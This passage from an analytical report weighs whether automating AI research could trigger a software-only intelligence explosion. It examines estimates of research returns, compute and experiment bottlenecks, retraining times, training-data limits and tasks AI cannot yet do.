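| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | Training efficiency | 0.96 |
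| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and compute at AI companies | Training efficiency | 1 |

For language models, changing the measure of research effort moves r from 1.9 to 0.96, across the threshold. Both measures are incomplete. A count of language papers omits ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision, and OpenAI's records omit the academic research its staff used. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. But academic ideas may matter less than their number suggests, since few universities can test whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models.

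### Is software improving threefold or tenfold a year?

Estimating r also requires a rate of software progress, and published rates for language models differ widely. The most common figure, a factor of 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64.

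Anson Ho, that paper's first author, now thinks the rate is about 10 a year once all of training is included. His estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), has an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he admits that he might give a different figure on another day.

The figures differ partly because the higher one includes post-training, in which developers refine a pretrained model, for instance by teaching it to reason through problems at length. The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some hard science and mathematics tests. But there is too little public data on how much compute companies use for post-training to establish a trend.

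Method matters at least as much. One approach is to pick a level of ability and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. Few models reach any given level, so a single pair can distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year, which is absurd.

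The other approach fits an equation relating compute, ability and release date to many models at once. It makes better use of the data but depends on the equation being right. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this error means the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. In a 2025 paper, Ho and other colleagues used three methods and got central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold growth a year. The lowest roughly matches the 4.5-month doubling time in the 17-month example.

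Some measured progress in AI software may not help developers build models more capable than those that already exist. Developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes the software look better than it is. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation doesn't help a developer build the most capable model in the world, because the developer has no larger model to copy.

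Epoch AI suggests that replacing a yearly factor of 3 with 10 should raise r several-fold. With steady growth, r would only about double, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, and the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. The OpenAI estimate would rise from 0.96 to about 2.0.

Even that assumes effort grew no faster when software improved tenfold than when it improved threefold. It probably did grow faster. According to OpenAI figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of the company's research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months of 2026. If so, dividing a recent rate of software progress by an older rate of effort growth overestimates r.

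### How much of the progress came from compute?

Counting only papers or people credits them with discoveries that growing compute made possible, and Ho and Whitfill show how large the correction could be. If compute accounts for two-thirds of effective research effort and labour for the rest, doubling the number of researchers with the same compute multiplies effort by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Every estimate of r then falls to a third of its earlier value. The paper-based estimates drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, and the OpenAI estimate drops to 0.32. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, stays above the threshold.

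This is the most damaging correction so far to the case for an explosion driven by software alone. It is not decisive, because the two-thirds weight assumes a particular formula for combining labour and compute, and because the calculation uses the lower rate of software progress. At a tenfold yearly rate, the language-model estimate of 1.9 would become roughly 4, and a third of that is about 1.3. Both corrections are defensible, but they move the estimate in opposite directions, each by more than the distance to the threshold.

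Training compute raises a separate problem. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model that a Chinese company released almost six years later. But the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the gap, and that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

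The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 10^23 calculations, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000-fold.

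Between the two measured points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year. If the pattern held, the advantage over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 every year even if nobody had discovered anything after the transformer. Researchers who estimate software progress as whatever compute growth doesn't explain would count this gain as the result of new research.

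Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from the move to the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. The other innovations Cunningham and colleagues tested added little. Their findings imply that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models.

A simple formula of theirs shows what could happen if developers stopped adding compute. Let C be capability, A the quality of the software and T training compute:

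**C = min(A, T) × T**

Suppose compute (T) is fixed at 100. Raising the level of software (A) from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 has no effect, because there is too little compute to use the better software. Automated researchers could then make major discoveries but have to wait for more chips to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as an extreme case. A good reply is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A company with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for other methods, and past data would give no evidence about those. Ho is inclined to think such methods are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them, but he doesn't rule out that a very large number of very capable AI researchers could find them.

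The experiments were also small. The largest used about 10^18 calculations, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating the pattern to at least five orders of magnitude more compute than Gundlach and colleagues tested. They did not study post-training. In the year before February 2026, AI systems improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if software progress mostly came from scale.

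### Gains the estimates leave out

Other omissions make r too low. The OpenAI estimate counts nearly all of the company's research staff and compute, including those used for post-training, but the threefold rate of software progress mostly reflects pretraining. Counting the effort spent on post-training without its results must lower r.

The missing results may be large. In a 2023 study of post-training, Davidson and colleagues found that a single innovation usually improved performance on the tasks it helped with by as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. These gains multiply with pretraining gains, so a twofold gain in each gives a fourfold gain overall. But one-off gains from separate techniques don't establish a growth rate, and the techniques may overlap.

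There is a similar gap for inference, where nobody has estimated r. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, but inference efficiency fits the feedback loop best because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability. Cheaper hardware explains part of that, and falling profit margins may explain some of the rest. If software accounted for even a tenfold yearly fall, it would be improving much faster than the usual estimate of threefold a year.

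### Naam's case against an explosion

The best-known recent argument that returns diminish too fast for an intelligence explosion comes from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues find a smaller shortfall with the model Naam draws on. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

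The economics writer Noah Smith argues in his blog essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that each further gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the previous one, because OpenAI's data indicate that AI can automate only short stretches of research. He adds that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and that the pace has not risen yet.

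Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who compared AI progress with research spending. They found that progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model implies that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Rising costs are weaker evidence that r is below 1 than they appear to be. On a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, each extra point takes a roughly constant multiple of compute, so a chart of the score against spending would flatten out whatever the value of r. Under Moore's law, each doubling came to need 18 times as much research effort as it once had, even though r was about 5. Ideas getting harder to find means only that β is positive, which hardly anyone doubts. For r to be below 1, each doubling of software efficiency would have to take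 more than twice the effort of the one before.

Naam makes a better argument in a follow-up essay about AI agents working in parallel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He charts how much a group's ability to solve hard problems improves as the number of agents grows, first up to 100 and then up to a billion. The experimental curves show far smaller gains than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, and at a billion agents the difference is several orders of magnitude. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop growing.

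If that holds for AI research, λ is low, and so is r. However, an explosion in Jones's equation only requires that more agents produce discoveries faster, not that they solve problems a single agent never could. A large group working on many moderately hard problems at once could speed up research a great deal if AI progress consists mostly of such problems. Many people also credit a large swarm of agents for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam acknowledges that experimental data are scarce and that the curves could change. Extrapolating from small groups to a billion agents deserves as much suspicion as extrapolating from small training runs to large ones.

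A METR study challenges the claim that the pace of progress has not risen. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay on the dispute, some critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities. They also objected that the public version of the study leaves out much of the data. Even if the pace did rise, r could still be below 1, because research effort at Anthropic was also growing.

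The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the pessimism about returns more directly. As Smith recounts his argument, AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI systems are unusually good at, where a very persistent researcher can find many results that were already within reach. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If human researchers have left many useful ideas untested for lack of time, the first automated researchers could find them quickly, and returns would for a while be higher than any estimate based on human research. How long that lasted would depend on how many such ideas there are, which nobody has measured.

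## Would experiments and training runs hold AI research back?

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes chips and time. An explosion driven by software alone would multiply the researchers without adding chips. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and a full training run can take months no matter how many researchers need the result. Most estimates of r leave out these limits.

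### How far can labour replace compute?

Suppose the number of AI researchers grows without limit while the chips stay the same. Economists would model the result with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a formula for how well one input makes up for a shortage of another. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

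**Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured so that today's level is 1. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and the substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The two are interchangeable when ρ = 1, and both are essential when ρ is below zero.

To find the ceiling on speed, keep K at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero (at ρ = −1, for example, it is 1/L), so only the compute term remains:

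**maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)**

With equal weights, α is ½ and the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, about 6 at −0.4 and 32 at −0.2. A ρ of −1 corresponds to a lab whose staff spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would save only the thinking time, so the lab could at most double its speed.

The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and equal weights.

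| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the value of ρ makes fairly little difference. It matters enormously at 100,000 times.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between just under 2 and about 100. The −0.4 estimate comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Epoch AI has argued that a limit this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

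Davidson was not sure where that last figure came from, but Jones's equation gives something close to it. The growth rate of software is E^λ ÷ A^β, so if research effort E has a ceiling while software quality A keeps rising, growth must eventually slow. With equal weights, growth falls back to its starting rate after at most r ÷ |ρ| doublings of software quality. If r is 1 and ρ is −0.4, the limit is two and a half doublings, or less than a sixfold improvement. If r is 1.4, as in the 17-month example, the limit is three and a half doublings at ρ = −0.4 and seven at ρ = −0.2. Automation would then produce a burst of progress, after which research would move more slowly than it did before the burst.

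Weighting labour and compute equally may also overstate labour's contribution. In a company that spends its money efficiently, α should match compute's share of the research budget. That share was roughly two-thirds in the OpenAI figures behind one of the estimates of r. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Two answers from the same data

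Manufacturing plants are a poor guide to AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit, but if it is below 1, research output has a ceiling unless compute also grows.

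The method assumes that companies keep costs down by shifting towards whichever input becomes cheaper. The size of the shift gives σ. For example, if σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages should lead a company to use about 2% more compute per employee.

The baseline model's inputs are labour and raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute one input for the other.

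The second model replaces raw compute with "near-frontier experiments", trials whose size keeps pace with the largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they had no good substitute for these experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

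The choice between the models decides whether an explosion is plausible. In this report's notation, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for one driven by software alone:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of one-third, r would have to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances.

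Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every variation they tried, but the baseline σ fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. That is below the threshold, although the implied ceiling would be in the hundreds.

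The frontier model's more basic problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this means assuming the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, and that their estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the model's nearly perfect fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is unimpressive, and its σ depends on how staff numbers moved with prices.

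Later figures cast doubt on the one-third ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share for final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI and, at two smaller Chinese companies, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. At OpenAI, all other research compute cost about nine times as much as the final runs. If that multiple had been the same every year, the error in the ratio would not affect σ, because the method uses only changes over time, but nobody has published the figures that would show whether it was.

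These budgets could support either side. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars on exploratory work if clever people could easily do without it. But a company that spends so much on exploration could save a lot by choosing its experiments better.

### Why Davidson expects weaker limits

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than nearly all the economic estimates. One reason is that those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over a range that wide.

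Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker limits. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because businesses can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first but later invent production methods that suit the new mix. In most industries this takes years or decades. Davidson supposes that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since working out which new research methods are reliable may itself require experiments.

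Davidson also infers ρ from an estimate of the maximum speed of software progress. He asks how much faster software would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on the existing chips. They could run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the code and look for different approaches to AI, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and a maximum below 30 times doubtful, so he puts ρ above −0.2. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the maximum is low.

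Davidson's stronger argument is about the quality of researchers. Economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas an explosion would also produce smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A sixfold speed-up would exceed the maximum from unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the manufacturing data, they concern AI research.

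Good researchers waste fewer experiments, a skill called research taste. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts, measures it as a multiplier on compute. A multiplier of 2 means making as much progress as someone with average taste would make with twice the compute for experiments. The multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points that AI systems gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One set of parameters for the AI Futures Model, which forecasters use to simulate AI progress, had put each doubling at about 8 points. With the new figure, better taste alone keeps progress accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result depends on assumptions about the parts of research taste that the test did not measure.

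Finally, the CES formula assumes that progress stops if either input runs short. Davidson replies that AI research offers several routes to better systems, and that only one of them has to work without much compute. Researchers could, for example, extrapolate from small trials, improve the scaffold around a model, or have models generate data for their successors.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

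Software progress also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Davidson argues that this removes the objection's premise, because the number of experiments would grow along with the number of researchers.

Whether experiments hold AI research back depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for experiments and another 100 for training its best model. If each experiment needs 1% of the best model's compute, or one unit, the company can run 100. If software efficiency then doubles, experiments that only have to match the ability of the old ones take half a unit each, and the company can run 200. But the doubling also raises the best model's effective compute. If experiments have to stay at 1% of that,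 each still takes one unit, and the company can still run only 100. Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to.

Davidson's best evidence that experiments and training runs need not hold AI research back comes from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

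That would be persuasive if software progress did not depend on scale. If much of the measured progress came from designs that save more compute in larger runs, growth in training compute could have hidden a slowdown in discovery. A method whose advantage grows with scale may also look unremarkable in a small trial. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models to much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the methods for doing this.

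Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite limits on compute at 10–40%. He defines one as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, in under a year with no new hardware. With r at 1.4 and a fixed number of experiments, growth would fall back to today's rate after seven doublings at ρ = −0.2 and fourteen at −0.1, so neither case would meet the definition. He does say that ρ values in this range could stop an explosion after a few orders of magnitude. For growth to reach 100,000-fold, r would have to be much higher, ρ would have to be almost exactly zero, or experiments would have to need less compute as software improves. The last seems the most likely, and researchers could test it by checking how well small trials predict the results of large ones.

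### A million researchers for one year

More chips would let a company run more experiments, but not do all its research at once. Trammell considers the extreme case of trying every possible model simultaneously and keeping the best. Even if each parameter (an adjustable number set by training) could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's storage technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to search selectively, using the results of one experiment to choose the next.

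A million researchers working for one year put in as many researcher-years as a thousand researchers working for a thousand years. If each round of experiments takes a week, the smaller group can learn from its results and change direction about 52,000 times. The larger group can try a thousand times as many ideas in each round, but it gets only 52 rounds. It could not make a discovery that year that depends on a chain of 200 results, each building on the last.

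Jones's equation allows for duplicated work but not for chains like this one. With λ at 0.7, discoveries would still come about 126 times as fast if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

Training is a sequence of steps, because each update to a model starts from the result of the one before. Trammell calls this the serial depth of an experiment. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them much sooner. Researchers who think faster still have to wait for the computation. If a research cycle consists of one day of thought and one day of computation, thinking a hundred times as fast shortens the cycle from 2 days to 1.01.

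Large groups also have to coordinate their work, but Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty coordinating them. If so, historical data can't show where the limit on parallel work lies, because research has rarely come close to it. An r above 1 would still be necessary for an explosion on fixed compute but no longer sufficient.

He lists several ways in which automation could compensate:

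- Each AI researcher can become more intelligent, so that every round of experiments achieves more.
- Developers could eventually make AI researchers differ from each other more than human colleagues do, through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).
- AI researchers would presumably not leave to found rival companies. Some economic models suggest that this alone would speed up technological development a great deal.

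Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he disputes that forecasters can work out from r alone whether and when it will happen.

### Retraining from scratch

The final training run is usually the longest sequential step in AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the run for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If every generation of AI researchers needs such a run before it can start work, the time between generations cannot be shorter than the run.

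Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because software progress can also shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

The analysis starts from a rough estimate that, if AI does all the research and no retraining is needed, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of the training run, which uses up one more doubling. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

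The delay is proportionally larger when progress accelerates quickly. In the 17-month example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software, so one extra doubling adds nearly 40%. In the most aggressive scenario Forethought considers, the number of doublings needed rises from one to two.

This reasoning assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs. Forethought also built a simple simulation without that assumption. In it, AI suddenly takes over all research, software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, and the latest training run took either 30 or 100 days. Half the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. Early efficiency gains have little effect because the original run was so large. If that run took 100 days, new training is four times as efficient after 60 days, but the total effective training behind the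 AI has grown only 1.6-fold.

The table shows how long the simulated explosion takes, measured to the date at which the equations give infinite capability.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

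Retraining roughly doubles the time an intelligence explosion takes if training runs start at 30 days, and triples it if they start at 100 days. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when AI research is automated, unless AI researchers can make a lot of progress without retraining.

Developers would probably stop using 100-day runs once software was improving that fast. A run mostly uses the algorithms available when it starts, so a long run falls behind one that starts later with better software. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date, the benefit of waiting grows exponentially, but each day of delay leaves one less day for training. The best compromise is a run about 1.44 times as long as software's doubling time, which is about 11 months if efficiency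 triples every year and about six weeks if it doubles every month. Using similar reasoning about hardware and software progress, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027. These estimates make Forethought's 30-day results more realistic than its 100-day ones, at least for a company that expects the acceleration.

Halving the calculations in a training run halves its length only if the developer can also reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence or complete them faster. Forethought notes that retraining could otherwise slow an intelligence explosion by much more than its estimates suggest. Ord's analysis of generation times implies that a minimum training time would eventually stop progress from accelerating through shorter generations, though each generation could still be a large improvement on the last.

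A developer can also improve AI researchers without training a new model. It can run the existing model more efficiently, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, or give it better tools and instructions. It can also post-train the model further, and Chan and colleagues suggest doing so repeatedly. Research on the next generation can continue while the current one trains, an overlap that Forethought's 20% estimate leaves out. None of these methods requires waiting months for a result, but there is no direct evidence of how much they could improve a model before it needed replacing.

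## Would missing data or work that AI cannot do slow it down?

A developer that keeps post-training the same model still needs training data. Until recently that was mostly human-written text, and the supply is growing too slowly. Automated researchers could also run into tasks they can't do, which people would have to keep doing at human speed. Either problem could weaken the feedback loop even if chips were plentiful.

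### The supply of text

Developers usually enlarge a model and its training text together, so a run with 100 times as much compute needs roughly ten times as much text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the text needed has roughly doubled every year. The amount people write doesn't double each year, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress.

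This limit applies less to mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. A developer gives the model a problem with a known solution, or a programming task with a set of tests, and lets it try many times. Training then reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts. The attempts serve as synthetic data (training examples that AI produces), so nobody has to write out solutions. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change code, run it and see whether training got faster.

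In biology, feedback often comes from physical experiments. Suppose a program's tests take a minute and an experiment on living cells takes three weeks. In a year, one computer can check more than 500,000 programs, while one laboratory bench produces about 17 results. A company can pay for more benches, but each experiment still takes three weeks and the results are noisy. Synthetic data can present existing knowledge about cells in new ways, but it can't reliably show what an untested drug will do to them.

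A shortage of text matters less for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Forethought points out in a 2026 essay that software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. If compute stays fixed, training sets have to keep improving in quality but don't have to keep growing.

### Is most software progress better data?

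Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the software progress analysts often call "algorithmic" comes from better data. His main example compares two open models with almost the same design, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge credits its training data, which contains vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

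He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change mattered more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a very similar experiment. The researchers took one public model design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest design and newest data reduced it by a factor of about 15. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so some of the savings seem to overlap.

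If data stopped improving while designs kept improving at the same rate, software progress would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier rate, and an r of 1.4 would drop to between 0.5 and 0.7. The real drop would be smaller, because people working on data would move to other problems. But forecasters who extrapolate past software progress are largely assuming that data will keep improving.

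The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity. Many design improvements also matter because they make large training runs possible. The experiment covers only pretraining, and most of its datasets are filtered versions of the same web crawl. The gains from filtering a fixed stock of text are limited.

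Ryan Greenblatt says that many of these improvements came from filtering the text in a new way, training a model on it and measuring the result, which automated researchers could also do. If so, automating AI research could speed up improvements in training data for a while.

### Beyond the best human examples

Forethought accepts that better data may account for a large part of past software progress. It is concerned about what happens at the "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Below the ceiling, a company can buy better data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Above it, AI systems have to produce better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer, which takes scarce compute.

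New techniques create another problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI system invented last week has no such literature. A few write-ups would not be enough, because language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Automated researchers might therefore fall behind people on the methods they invent, even if they match them on existing ones.

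Forethought concludes that both problems would slow an explosion but that it would still accelerate, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, would take one. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, which is still much faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

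The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays the same. If the second step's data were so hard to produce that the step also took six months, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects a constant handicap because neither step can draw on a stock of human examples, but the replacements may not be equally hard to make. Checking answers may get harder as the problems do, and nobody has measured how quickly.

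Millidge draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same spending on experts. He argues that if companies have to pay people to cover one skill after another, their models still lack the core learning ability that general intelligence requires, and he doubts that this approach will suddenly lead to superintelligence. Forethought expects automated researchers to discover a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. The two therefore disagree about whether systems that learn inefficiently can become good enough at research to invent more efficient ones. Forethought concedes that the need for data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to happen before automated researchers can make that discovery.

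### The slowest essential task

People have to do whatever research tasks AI can't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks weak links. Output depends mostly on whichever task is scarcest, however cheap the others become.

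For example, suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. If the rest is unchanged, the project takes ten days. It is ten times faster, and no further improvement in the automated part can make it faster still. In general:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ s)**

Here u is the share of the work that AI can't do, and s is how many times faster it does the rest. If u is 10%, the work as a whole goes 5.3 times faster when s is 10 and 9.2 times faster when s is 100. It never goes more than 10 times faster, however large s is.

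Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Even so, leaving a tenth of the work unautomated rules out only unlimited acceleration. A tenfold speed-up would still meet the looser definition of an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasted.

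The limit also rises if AI keeps learning new tasks. The maximum speed-up is 20 when 5% of the work is left to people, 100 when 1% is left, and 1,000 when 0.1% is left. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, if automation advances once and then stops, research gets a one-time boost and its growth rate eventually returns to the old level. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a faster exponential rate. For example, if the remaining share halves every year, effective research effort doubles every year. With r at 1.4, technology then improves about 2.6-fold every year, a rate that stays constant. Growth explodes in this model only once AI has taken over every task.

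The share of work that AI cannot do could shrink faster as AI improves, since better AI automates more research, which produces better AI sooner. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this loop into a model that they fit to American data. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved as they did.

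Economic growth in their simulations accelerates surprisingly slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These figures are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses automated in each period.

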